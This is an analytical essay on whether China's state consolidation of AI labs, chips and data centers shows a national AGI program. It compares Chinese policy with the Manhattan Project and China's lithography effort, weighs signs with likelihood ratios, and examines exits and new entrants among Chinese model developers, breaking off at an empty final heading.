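# State consolidation of AI labs and computing power as evidence of a national AGI program

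## The question, the institutions and the dispute over China's aims

Governments have begun to consolidate AI companies and the computing power they depend on. They merge firms, name "national teams", buy shares in labs, link data centers and allocate scarce chips. Some observers see these steps as signs of a national program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Others see them as ordinary support for an industry. China is the main case because most of the evidence and argument concern it.

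In 2026 China's state AI fund bought a stake in DeepSeek, whose R1 model had shown a year earlier that a Chinese lab could come close to the best American ones. Dozens of other Chinese companies kept training models that compete with DeepSeek's. It is hard to tell from outside whether Beijing chose DeepSeek as a national champion but left its rivals in business, or bought the stake for some other reason.

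The possible explanations differ mainly in who decides. In a single program, one authority sets an AGI goal and can assign people, chips and data to it over their owners' objections. In a parallel program, several competing teams pursue the same AGI goal while one state authority funds and steers them. Under industrial policy, the state builds up a sector without one technical goal or one team. Some consolidation happens without any plan, because weak companies sell themselves to strong ones when money runs short, and people share machines when they cannot buy enough.

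### What a frontier lab needs

A frontier lab is an organization that trains AI models close to the best available. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings in a model until it predicts or solves problems well. Training one of the largest models takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The lab needs these chips, data centers with enough electricity to run them, large amounts of text, code and images to train on, skilled researchers, and money. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing capacity of the chips and data centers.

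China is better supplied with AI talent than with compute and capital, which are both tight. Half of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, according to *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026), though not all of them work there. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. US export controls also prevent China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

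Consolidation is any step that puts labs, chips, data centers or data under fewer owners or common direction. A merger puts two labs' staff and machines under one management. A designation, such as a place on a "national team", gives a company an official task without changing its ownership. A state shareholding gives the government a claim on profits and sometimes voting rights. Pooling data centers lets one operator assign work to machines that belong to many owners, and directing chips determines which labs can train a large model. A state can also pool training data. Each of these steps has uses unrelated to AGI. For example, a government that only wanted cheap computing for small factories would also link its data centers.

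### The Chinese institutions

The Communist Party's Politburo sets broad policy direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into plans. Below them, six bodies or kinds of body come up repeatedly.

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy as a whole and, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), oversees computing infrastructure and data policy.
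- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs policy for manufacturing and telecommunications.
- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises the central enterprises, the large companies that the central government owns.
- The National Data Administration, which began work in 2023 under the NDRC, promotes the sharing of data and helps to coordinate the national computing network.
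- The Central Science and Technology Commission is a Party body that coordinates science policy across the ministries; Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was leading it in early 2025, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.
- Provincial governments write their own AI plans, pay their own subsidies and compete with one another for companies and talent.

The lead agency on AI has changed several times. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, divides the years since 2017 into four eras. The science ministry led in the first and the internet regulator in the second. In the third, after ChatGPT appeared, the NDRC rose to prominence alongside the regulator. The paper lists the key agency for the fourth era, which began with DeepSeek's R1, as "TBD". As of July 2025, no agency was the obvious headquarters for a single program.

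### The case that AGI is a state goal

The two camps disagree about whether the Chinese state itself is pursuing AGI as a central project, but they agree on many of the facts. Both accept that Chinese leaders give AI very high priority, that the founders of DeepSeek and several other labs say they are aiming for AGI, and that public money supports institutes with AGI in their names. They also agree that companies build most of the leading models and that Beijing wants factories, hospitals and offices to adopt AI quickly.

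The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, makes the broadest argument that Beijing is pursuing AGI. It traces the strategy from the State Council's 2017 AI plan, through Xi Jinping's addresses to the Politburo in 2018 and April 2025, to the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which sets targets for spreading AI through the economy by 2027, 2030 and 2035. In this account, frontier research and wide deployment are two pillars of one strategy, joined by a planning apparatus that is becoming more centralized. Deployment brings growth and legitimacy, while frontier research brings independence from foreign technology. Jamestown argues that the amount of applied AI in Chinese policy therefore doesn't prove that Beijing is indifferent to AGI, because applied AI is only half of the strategy.

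Jamestown's evidence is strongest for the cities and provinces. In 2020 Beijing's municipal government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In 2023 the city issued measures for AGI that included pooling compute across several cloud providers. Anhui wrote a three-year AGI action plan, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed the subfields of AGI it wanted teams to work on. At the national level, the argument depends more on interpretation. The term "general large models", meaning models not tied to one industry, was used at an MIIT meeting in June 2025, and Jamestown treats this as AGI entering industrial strategy. The AI+ plan may also reflect an AGI ambition, but readers have to infer it, because none of the passages Jamestown quotes from the plan contains the Chinese term for AGI.

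The research institutes provide stronger evidence. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) define AGI as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive operations, and count it as a goal of the national government. They describe two state-funded research blocs, the country's largest in the field, which have both set up in the same development zone in Wuhan. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the first and is building a large multimodal model there with Huawei. The second links Peking University, Tsinghua University and BIGAI. Its researchers are building a simulated society with millions of virtual inhabitants, on the theory that an AI must act in a world, not only read about one, to become general. In January 2025 the main state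 funder of basic science included this kind of work in its guide for AGI research.

So the Chinese state does pay for AGI research under that name. It is harder to argue that the Wuhan work amounts to a central project. The two blocs start from different theories, and Hannas and colleagues themselves stress that China is exploring several paths at once. The scale is also modest. Wuhan's AI computing center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual, it equals the rated output of about 400 Nvidia H100 chips, when American companies were assembling clusters of 100,000.

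Further evidence comes from Singer and Sheehan, who are not in this camp. They relay reports that authorities in Zhejiang province screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and that some employees gave up their passports. These measures are state control over a frontier lab's people and money, two of the inputs a single program would have to control. They kept the researchers in place, but the reports don't describe officials telling them what to build.

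### The case for diffusion and many actors

In early 2025 ChinaTalk published a debate on the question between a Believer and a Skeptic, and judged that the Skeptic made the stronger case. Much of the Skeptic's argument traces official phrases to the funding behind them. The AI "megaproject" that came out of the 2017 plan spread about $300 million over dozens of small research projects. The Politburo mentioned AGI in spring 2023, and some months later an article in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialized AI. MIIT then opened a funding round that listed AGI with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and the data centers the ministry envisioned held 1,024 chips each. Even the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years covered robots, new materials and biomanufacturing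 along with AI models.

The sharpest exchange was over why China had no giant clusters. The Believer blamed export controls and said China would have built them with more chips. The Skeptic answered that, by some estimates, China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that they were scattered across small and often idle sites. The Skeptic accepted that chips were short but argued that a government with one overriding AGI project would have gathered the ones it had. This argument holds only if the chips were of kinds that work well together and someone in Beijing had the power to move them, and the debate did not establish either point.

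Chan, whose April 2026 testimony the Brookings Institution published, was blunter. He said the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to strengthen many sectors at once. He did call China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like", with Huawei coordinating the factories and the equipment makers. That drive shows that Beijing can openly organize such an effort when it wants one. It doesn't establish that the chips are for AGI, because a state worried about its army or its car industry would need them too.

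Others in this camp look at how policy reaches companies. Singer and Sheehan called AI+ "more like a policy meme" than a plan with assigned duties, a rallying cry whose details others fill in. Liaoning province responded with a target of 100 billion yuan for its own AI industry by 2027. Yu describes the arrangement as "managed pluralism", in which the state provides energy, computing hubs, protected demand for Chinese chips and a supply of graduates, and companies compete within those conditions. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments from Stanford, Charles Sun argued that companies follow policy because it pays, before anyone orders them to. He cited a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and power costs cut by up to half for some data centers that run Chinese chips.

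The state still has a great deal of control under this kind of pluralism. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) described officials intent on domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. A government can want this control over how AI is used without wanting to build AGI first.

### The wording of the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets Chinese policy for 2026 to 2030, gave both camps a new text to argue over in March 2026. After listing technologies to encourage, such as AI agents and AI-powered robots, the plan says China will "explore" development paths for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. According to the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, this takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

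The term can mean artificial general intelligence in the American sense of a machine with human-like range, or simply general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina, preferred the second translation. She also noted that the government's 2026 work report, a one-year plan, does not mention AGI, which suggests it is a longer-term aim. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called the phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and took "explore" as a sign that Beijing doubts whether ever larger models are the only route. Whether it was the first depends on the translation, because the same Chinese characters appear in a line about mathematical models for general AI that the Jamestown Foundation quotes from the 2017 plan.

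Comparing the wording with the rest of the Plan helps more than consulting a dictionary. The drafters demanded "extraordinary measures" and decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields, but not in AI models. For the largest computing clusters, they asked for feasibility studies. A separate list of frontier science includes a brain-inspired general intelligence system as one item under brain research. AI is certainly more prominent than in the previous plan. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to DigiChina, counted 52 mentions, up from six, while AI Safety in China counted 30. But most of those mentions concern putting AI to use, and the chapter on innovation promises leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes, which is close to the opposite of what a single program requires. All this is good evidence about Beijing's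 announced policy but much weaker evidence against a secret program, which nobody would write into a public plan.

### How the dispute has moved in 2026

The two camps disagree partly because they ask different questions. Jamestown and the CSET authors ask whether AGI is among the state's goals. ChinaTalk asked whether Chinese leaders believe that AI better than people at nearly all mental work is likely within years, and are spending accordingly. A government could answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and the documents up to the spring of 2026 fit that combination better than either camp's full position.

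Since then the second answer has become less certain. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen specialists in September and found that the old certainty about China's lack of interest in AGI was weakening. Most of the change he reported was in the companies. A leaked transcript from May showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, telling investors that he was committed to AGI, and Chorzempa believed, more than most of his colleagues, that Chinese labs were serious about it. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology, though they value it for what it does for other industries. In mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reported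 Sheehan's view that no outlet with such authority had used stronger language on the subject, and added that some readers take the warning as the journal's own opinion. Publishing it shows that the publishers take very powerful AI seriously, but they may not be building it.

ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic but said it would change its mind if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" while their public tone changed. The tone has begun to change, but whether the share purchases, mergers and linked data centers of the past two years count as radical centralization depends on what a single program would look like from outside.

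## What a single AGI program would look like from outside

An observer should write down the possible explanations, and what each would lead one to expect, before looking at the events. Otherwise, almost any event can be made to fit almost any theory. For example, an observer who already believes in a national program could take a merger of two Chinese labs as a sign that Beijing is combining its resources, but could also take their staying separate as a sign that it is backing several teams to be safe.

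### Four hypotheses

The first hypothesis is a single program, distinguished by an authority's power to override the owners of labs, chips and data. Announced goals and corporate cooperation don't establish that power, since governments announce goals constantly and companies often cooperate because it is profitable. An outsider can tell who is in charge when a company has to comply against its will.

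The second is a parallel program, in which one state funder supports several teams. The Jamestown Foundation describes something close to this, officially called the "new national system". The state builds computing centers, funds competitions and research, and sets standards. It expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs at scale. This system is a parallel AGI program only if the support depends on progress toward AGI, and it is industrial policy if Alibaba could get the same support for a good warehouse-management model.

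Under the third possibility, ordinary industrial policy, the state may still buy shares, build data centers and press weak firms to merge. It can even put competitors in one laboratory for a few years, as Japan did with its chipmakers in the 1970s, without turning them into one team.

The fourth hypothesis is a chip shortage, which leads companies to merge or share machines without any plan, though officials may step in to ration the supply. If this is right, the sharing should decrease when chips become easier to buy.

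| Hypothesis | Who sets the technical goal | What happens to a strong lab outside the favored team | Who gets scarce chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | One state authority | It loses people, chips or permission to train | The program, ahead of everyone else |
| Parallel program | One state authority, for several teams | It can win funding by working toward AGI | The teams that make progress |
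| Industrial policy | Each company | It keeps competing | Companies that can pay, some with subsidies |
| Response to scarcity | Each company | It survives if it can find compute | Whoever can pay, share or persuade a rationing official |

A country can fit more than one row at once, and it can move between them. The United States did so during the Second World War.

### How earlier programs were organized

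The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, is the usual comparison for a national AGI effort, but it took almost three years to acquire the structure people now associate with it. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, begins with a government committee in October 1939, whose first outlay was $6,000. University laboratories did most of the early work, largely with money from private foundations. An outsider in 1941 would have seen committees and research grants. By the summer of 1942 the scientists and the Army were running parallel organizations, with nobody to settle disputes between them, and the project struggled to get scarce materials. In September the Army put one officer, Leslie Groves, in charge of everything. Within two days he had secured a higher priority for materials and a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had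 hesitated to buy.

Groves's authority mattered because it gave him first claim on scarce inputs. American manufacturers had to fill wartime orders according to priority ratings. In September 1942 the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, gained the power to put a top AAA rating on its own orders where it needed to, according to its official history (1947). Officials kept the project's overall rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention, so anyone who saw only that rating would have taken the project for ordinary construction.

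The project also brought scientists together. Arthur Compton, who led the work on chain reactions, moved it to Chicago in 1942, and Enrico Fermi came from New York and Glenn Seaborg from Berkeley. The project closed only some of the competing work. That spring its scientists had four ways of making bomb material and couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November Groves and the military committee overseeing the project cancelled the centrifuge, which had earlier received much of the money for separating uranium, and moved the other three methods on to full-scale plants.

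A single program can contain rival approaches, as the Manhattan Project did. China's variety of approaches to AGI, which CSET described again in December 2025, therefore does not prove that the country lacks a single program. The Manhattan Project, however, also had someone who could end one of its approaches.

The last feature was secrecy. In 1940 the government's science chief, Vannevar Bush, blocked further publication on uranium, and many workers didn't know what they had been making until they heard radio reports about Hiroshima. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov took the silence itself as a clue. He noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that a bomb project must be under way.

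China's own model is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. From late 1962, a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could call on ministries, provinces and the army for whatever the bomb project needed. Scientists left Beijing for a remote site in Qinghai province, and the physicist Wang Ganchang worked under a false name for 17 years. When officials now speak of a "new" national system, the old system is the one used for this program.

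These two cases give five signs to look for: a single authority, first claim on scarce inputs, transfer of people, closure of competing work, and secrecy. The signs apply imperfectly to AI because both cases were weapons programs whose only customer was the state. A leading AI lab has users and often shareholders, who would notice if it stopped releasing models, so closing one would be much harder to hide than cancelling the centrifuge was.

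### China's lithography program

A more recent case is China's effort to build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Most of the account rests on a handful of anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government responded to questions.

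According to those sources, the government runs the project as part of a semiconductor strategy under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science commission. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. The project therefore has a single authority at the top, while Huawei does much of the daily organizing.

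The state got its key people mostly by paying them. Since 2019 China has offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. The Shenzhen team included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers. Huawei also posted employees to factories and research centers around the country, where semiconductor staff often sleep on site and can't go home during the working week. Many people moved, but Reuters described no case of officials taking engineers from a Chinese employer that wanted to keep them.

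China went to great lengths to hide its project to build an EUV lithography machine. Recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use the false names even with former colleagues they recognized. Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing, and intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying the parts. Even so, the project left public traces. A state optics institute in Changchun that worked on the prototype advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. In Shanghai, a team under ASML's former head of light sources filed eight patents in 18 months. An outsider could have worked out that China was trying to build an EUV machine, but the laboratory's existence and progress were much better hidden.

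The secrecy has since loosened. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported in October that Huawei's Richard Yu had told international media that China was developing EUV machines. The same month, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented its own EUV light source and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade. They suspected that such announcements were partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. A startup seeking publicity doesn't look like part of a sealed program, though it could still supply one. There is no sign that anyone has shut down competing lithography work.

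Central coordination has not brought quick results, either. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the EUV prototype had still made no chips as of August. For the older deep ultraviolet machines, it compared a Chinese target of five a year with ASML's 130. According to *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026), Huawei has also been organizing the deep ultraviolet effort, backing suppliers of critical parts and connecting them with chipmakers such as SMIC.

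If the sources are right, they support Chan's comparison of China's chip drive to the Manhattan Project. But lithography suits central direction unusually well. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China isn't starting from zero because commercial EUV machines already exist. No AGI exists to take apart and copy, so a government has less reason to bet on one team. The chip program is also easy to mistake for an AI program. Semafor headlined its summary of the investigation *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025).

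### Strong and weak marks

An event is strong evidence of a single AGI program if it would be rare without one, and weak evidence if it would be common either way.

A government order for a rival lab to stop training is strong evidence of a single AGI program, because a government that only wanted a healthy AI industry would have no reason to stop one of its best companies. The reason for the order still needs checking, since a regulator might halt a lab over a data leak or politically unacceptable answers. The evidence is strongest if the lab's staff and chips then move to another lab.

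Taking chips from an unwilling owner is also strong evidence, at least against the industrial policy hypothesis, since companies will stop buying chips that the state may seize. It is weaker evidence against the scarcity hypothesis, because a government that is badly short of chips might requisition them for the army or hospitals. The observer therefore has to find out where the chips went.

The forced reassignment of top researchers would also suggest a single AGI program, but only if they came from private labs, because state institutes routinely move their own staff. The reported measures in Zhejiang to keep DeepSeek's employees from leaving do not amount to forced reassignment.

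Ministry plans and share purchases by state funds are weak evidence of a single AGI program, though they do show that the state cares about a field. Beijing also writes plans and buys shares in robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing, and nobody infers from this that it has a secret crash program in biomanufacturing.

The signs that are easiest to check from outside so far point against a single program. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS study of the security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable systems in June 2026. CNAS had no motive to exaggerate these companies' independence, since the study is critical of the Party's control over companies. The developers also release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. This is nearly the opposite of Bush's ban on publication.

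By the spring of 1942, the American methods shared a funder and none of the laboratories was selling its results to the public. This weakens the argument that China is now at the same stage of a single program, with several methods still running and the cancellations yet to come. A hidden team working alongside the public labs is harder to rule out, though it would have to find thousands of chips and some very good researchers.

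### Measuring the strength of a sign

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference between strong and weak. It is the probability of seeing a sign if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true:

likelihood ratio = P(sign if there is a single program) ÷ P(sign if there is only industrial policy)

The ratio then changes the observer's opinion by a simple rule:

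posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the sign appeared, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state fund would buy a minority stake in a leading lab 80% of the time under a single program and 60% of the time under industrial policy. The ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3. Suppose also that outsiders would learn of an order to stop a rival's training 40% of the time under a single program and 2% of the time under industrial policy, a ratio of 40 ÷ 2, or 20. An observer who initially put the probability of a single program at 10% would raise it to about 13% after learning of the stake alone, or to about 69% after learning of the order alone.

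Even if a single program exists, the order is less likely than the other event, because the program might not need to stop anyone or might do so quietly. But the order is much better evidence, because it would hardly ever happen without such a program. The 2% also includes the chance of a false report. If rumors of this kind were wrong often enough to raise it to 10%, the ratio would fall from 20 to 4, so a story from two anonymous sources is weaker evidence than a published decree.

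The observer can use the same numbers when a sign doesn't appear. If no order comes to light, the ratio is 60 ÷ 98, or about 0.6, and the observer's estimate drops from 10% to about 6%. If the state buys no stake, the ratio is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, and the estimate drops slightly further. So the absence of a weak sign can be more informative than its presence.

Each ratio compares only two hypotheses. A state fund might be just as likely to buy a stake under a parallel program as under a single one, in which case the purchase doesn't help distinguish them. With four hypotheses, the observer needs four probabilities for every sign, and combining several signs takes extra care because they often have a common cause. The probabilities are judgments, and two sensible people will choose different ones, but writing them down lets them see which ones they disagree about.

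### CSET's indicator lists

*China's Advanced AI Research*, a 2022 CSET study that predates ChatGPT, is the most systematic public attempt to say what outsiders should watch for in China. In it, Hannas, Chang and colleagues proposed a "watchboard" to give early warning of Chinese progress toward general AI. They noted that analysts had indicators for weapons of mass destruction but nothing similar for general AI, because experts don't agree on what it is and nobody has built it.

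One proposal for detecting a single AGI program uses three lists. The first has about thirty general indicators, from budget increases to a rise in the breeding of laboratory primates. The second names research topics that deserve attention, such as brain-computer implants and whole-brain emulation. The third is a set of keywords in English and Chinese. Software periodically searches databases of papers, news feeds and the internet for these keywords and sends alerts to human analysts.

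Five entries on the first list bear directly on consolidation:

- concentrations or movements of known actors
- the disappearance of significant researchers or lines of research
- increases in or concentrations of computing resources, including virtual networks
- "black" AI programs, meaning secret ones
- new requirements to bring data back into the country, where developers can train on it

The list overlaps closely with the signs from the weapons programs. Flyorov's discovery in 1942 would have counted under the second entry, and the mention of virtual networks covers data centers that stay in separate places but work through one system. The list has no entry for closing a competitor or taking chips from an owner. It was meant to detect progress toward general AI by anyone, and a concentration of chips can speed up a private company as much as a state program.

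The lists also don't weight the signs, so an arms-race editorial and a vanished research team each get one line. The study suggested surveying AI experts to decide which news the system should display most prominently, but that ranking wouldn't measure how much more likely each sign is if a program exists than if it doesn't. An analyst who only counted alerts could become confident in a conclusion that a dozen weak signs barely support.

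Hannas and colleagues acknowledged how easily they had missed a real concentration of AI work in Wuhan, even though all the evidence was public. One school at Wuhan University produced more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other institution in 2015, and it ranked second in 2020. Two researchers at another university in the city had won grants of $10.2 million and $2.8 million from the national science foundation, when similar grants averaged under $120,000, but Hannas and colleagues set these aside as outliers. They also missed that in May 2021 a large AI computing center opened in Wuhan, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the local development zone announced a general AI platform there.

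Noticing Wuhan earlier would have given only limited evidence of a single AGI program. A single program would explain why people, money and computing power had all gathered there, but so would a city government that was good at attracting institutes.

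## Mergers, exits and new entrants among Chinese model developers

The number of AI labs in a country can fall because the state merged some of them or because some ran out of money. The two look similar from outside, since in both cases companies disappear, their researchers move elsewhere and the remaining companies grow. The Chinese government has merged many companies before, and those cases suggest what to look for among the labs.

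### How the Chinese state merges companies

At the end of 2014 China had two big train makers, CSR and CNR. Both were profitable central enterprises, and they had been underbidding each other for foreign contracts. The State Council approved a plan to combine them, which followed the steps of an ordinary stock-market merger. CSR issued 1.1 new shares for every CNR share, CNR's shares stopped trading, and in June 2015 the combined company took the name CRRC. Outside shareholders voted on the deal, but the state controlled both companies.

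The state merged the shipbuilders CSSC and CSIC by starting with the parent companies. In October 2019 SASAC announced that the State Council had approved the merger, and it moved both into a new state-owned group. No purchase was needed because the state already owned both outright. Their main listed subsidiaries stayed separate until 2025, when one absorbed the other by giving about 0.13 of its own shares for each of the other's.

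The train merger did little to combine duplicate engineering teams. CRRC kept the high-speed train factories in Qingdao and Changchun, which came from opposite sides of the merger, as separate subsidiaries. Each then built its own version of the next high-speed train, the Fuxing, to a common standard. So even a merger approved by the cabinet can leave two teams working on the same product.

The train makers were healthy when the state combined them, and no investor was forcing them to sell. In a market shakeout, the weakest companies usually exit first, around the time their money runs out. Any buyer has to negotiate a price with the seller, and new companies can still enter the market.

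SASAC could merge these companies because it represented their owner, the state. The best-known AI startups are not central enterprises, although state investors hold minority stakes in several of them. To merge two private labs, officials would have to pressure them in some other way, such as by delaying a stock listing or chip deliveries, and the companies might then announce the merger as a voluntary purchase. To tell whether a sale was voluntary, an observer therefore needs to know what happened to both companies in the months before it.

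### The six "AI tigers"

The Chinese startups most exposed to a shakeout are the six "AI tigers": 01.AI, Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai). All six set out to train large general-purpose models, but two have since given that up.

01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training such models in mid-2024 and turned to products for gaming companies and legal services, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). Baichuan began cutting back at the end of 2024 to focus on healthcare, and neither company sold itself to a rival.

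Zhipu raised about $556 million by going public in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, and MiniMax raised about $616 million there a day later, according to T. K. Lin's *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* (2026). By April 20, Zhipu's shares had risen to about eight times their initial price and MiniMax's to more than five times. Companies in that position can raise more money on their own and have little need for a rescue.

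Moonshot's Kimi assistant fell from 36 million monthly users in November 2024 to fewer than 10 million by September 2025. If Beijing had wanted to merge a struggling lab into a stronger one, Moonshot would have been an obvious candidate. Instead, the company put 80% of its effort into basic model research, and its investors kept funding it. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, attracted so many users that the company ran short of computing capacity. *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (China Money Network, 2026) put its value at $50 billion in September. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that it was also considering a Shanghai listing, partly because it needed cash and partly because too many companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong.

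StepFun found a niche in devices. Its models run on 42 million phones and cars, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a column on the company's planned listing. iFeng reported in *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) that StepFun raised more than 20 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion) in the first five months of 2026, while its 2025 revenue was nearly 500 million yuan.

The state intervened over where Moonshot and StepFun were registered. Many Chinese startups are legally owned by a holding company in a place such as the Cayman Islands, which makes it easier to raise foreign money. *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (Withers, 2026) describes how the securities regulator tightened its rules on these "red chip" structures in 2026. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April, and Moonshot had to move its legal home to mainland China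 before it could get approval to list. Regulators therefore had leverage over a leading lab that badly needed money. The reported condition was a change of legal home, and there is no sign that they also asked Moonshot to combine with a competitor.

### Why some labs gave up

Price cuts caused much of the harm to startups. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (David Lin, 2026) dates the price war to May 2024, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model for business customers by 99%. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. These companies have other profitable businesses and can sell AI at a loss for years, while a startup whose only product is a model has to use its investors' money to match their prices.

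Costs didn't fall with prices. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 12 times its revenue of 191 million. MiniMax lost roughly 3.6 billion yuan in the first three quarters. Much of the startups' spending went on computing and staff, and they were competing for both with far richer companies. ByteDance alone planned to spend more than $23 billion on AI-related purchases in 2026, about 20 times what Zhipu and MiniMax together raised when they listed.

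The big companies have also offered millions to researchers at rival labs, and recruiting is easier because the whole industry is within a two-hour flight. For a lab with a few dozen important researchers, losing several can set back the next model. That makes it harder to raise money, which in turn makes the remaining staff easier to hire away. People also leave the big companies. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) mentions a former engineer on Tencent's Hunyuan model who was raising money for his own startup, and a former ByteDance intern with a $200 million lab. They chose where to go rather than being reassigned by an authority.

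The price war and the cost of training fit the timing of 01.AI's and Baichuan's exits better than DeepSeek's success does, and no state directive is needed to explain that timing. DoNews attributes the tigers' different paths to the shock of DeepSeek's success, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after 01.AI had stopped training large models and Baichuan had begun to cut back.

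The price war has also continued long after the first exits. In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model permanent, and *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) found Chinese developers still competing hard on price in June. If one authority were directing these labs, it would be paying several of them to take customers from one another, which would be an odd use of money. But a government that wanted cheap AI in every factory might still welcome the lower prices.

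### The newcomers

As 01.AI and Baichuan retreated, much larger companies entered from other industries, including the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared miHoYo to Epic Games, Xiaomi to Apple and Meituan to DoorDash.

Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached OpenRouter's top three in June 2026, the month of its release. OpenRouter's customers are a small part of the world's AI users, but the models are plainly competitive.

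Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. A national AGI program with first claim on scarce materials, as the Manhattan Project had, would presumably have wanted those chips for itself, so LongCat 2.0 is stronger evidence against such a program than most new entrants are. The program may have had no use for that type of chip. It may also have had enough chips already, but China's general shortage of compute makes that unlikely.

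Entry by companies this size also makes the exits weaker evidence of consolidation, which would be expected to reduce the number of serious competitors. Two thinly funded startups dropped out, but at least two companies with large revenues entered. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models. His list still includes Baichuan, so he is evidently counting every company that maintains a family of models, including those that have narrowed their aims.

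### Provincial competition

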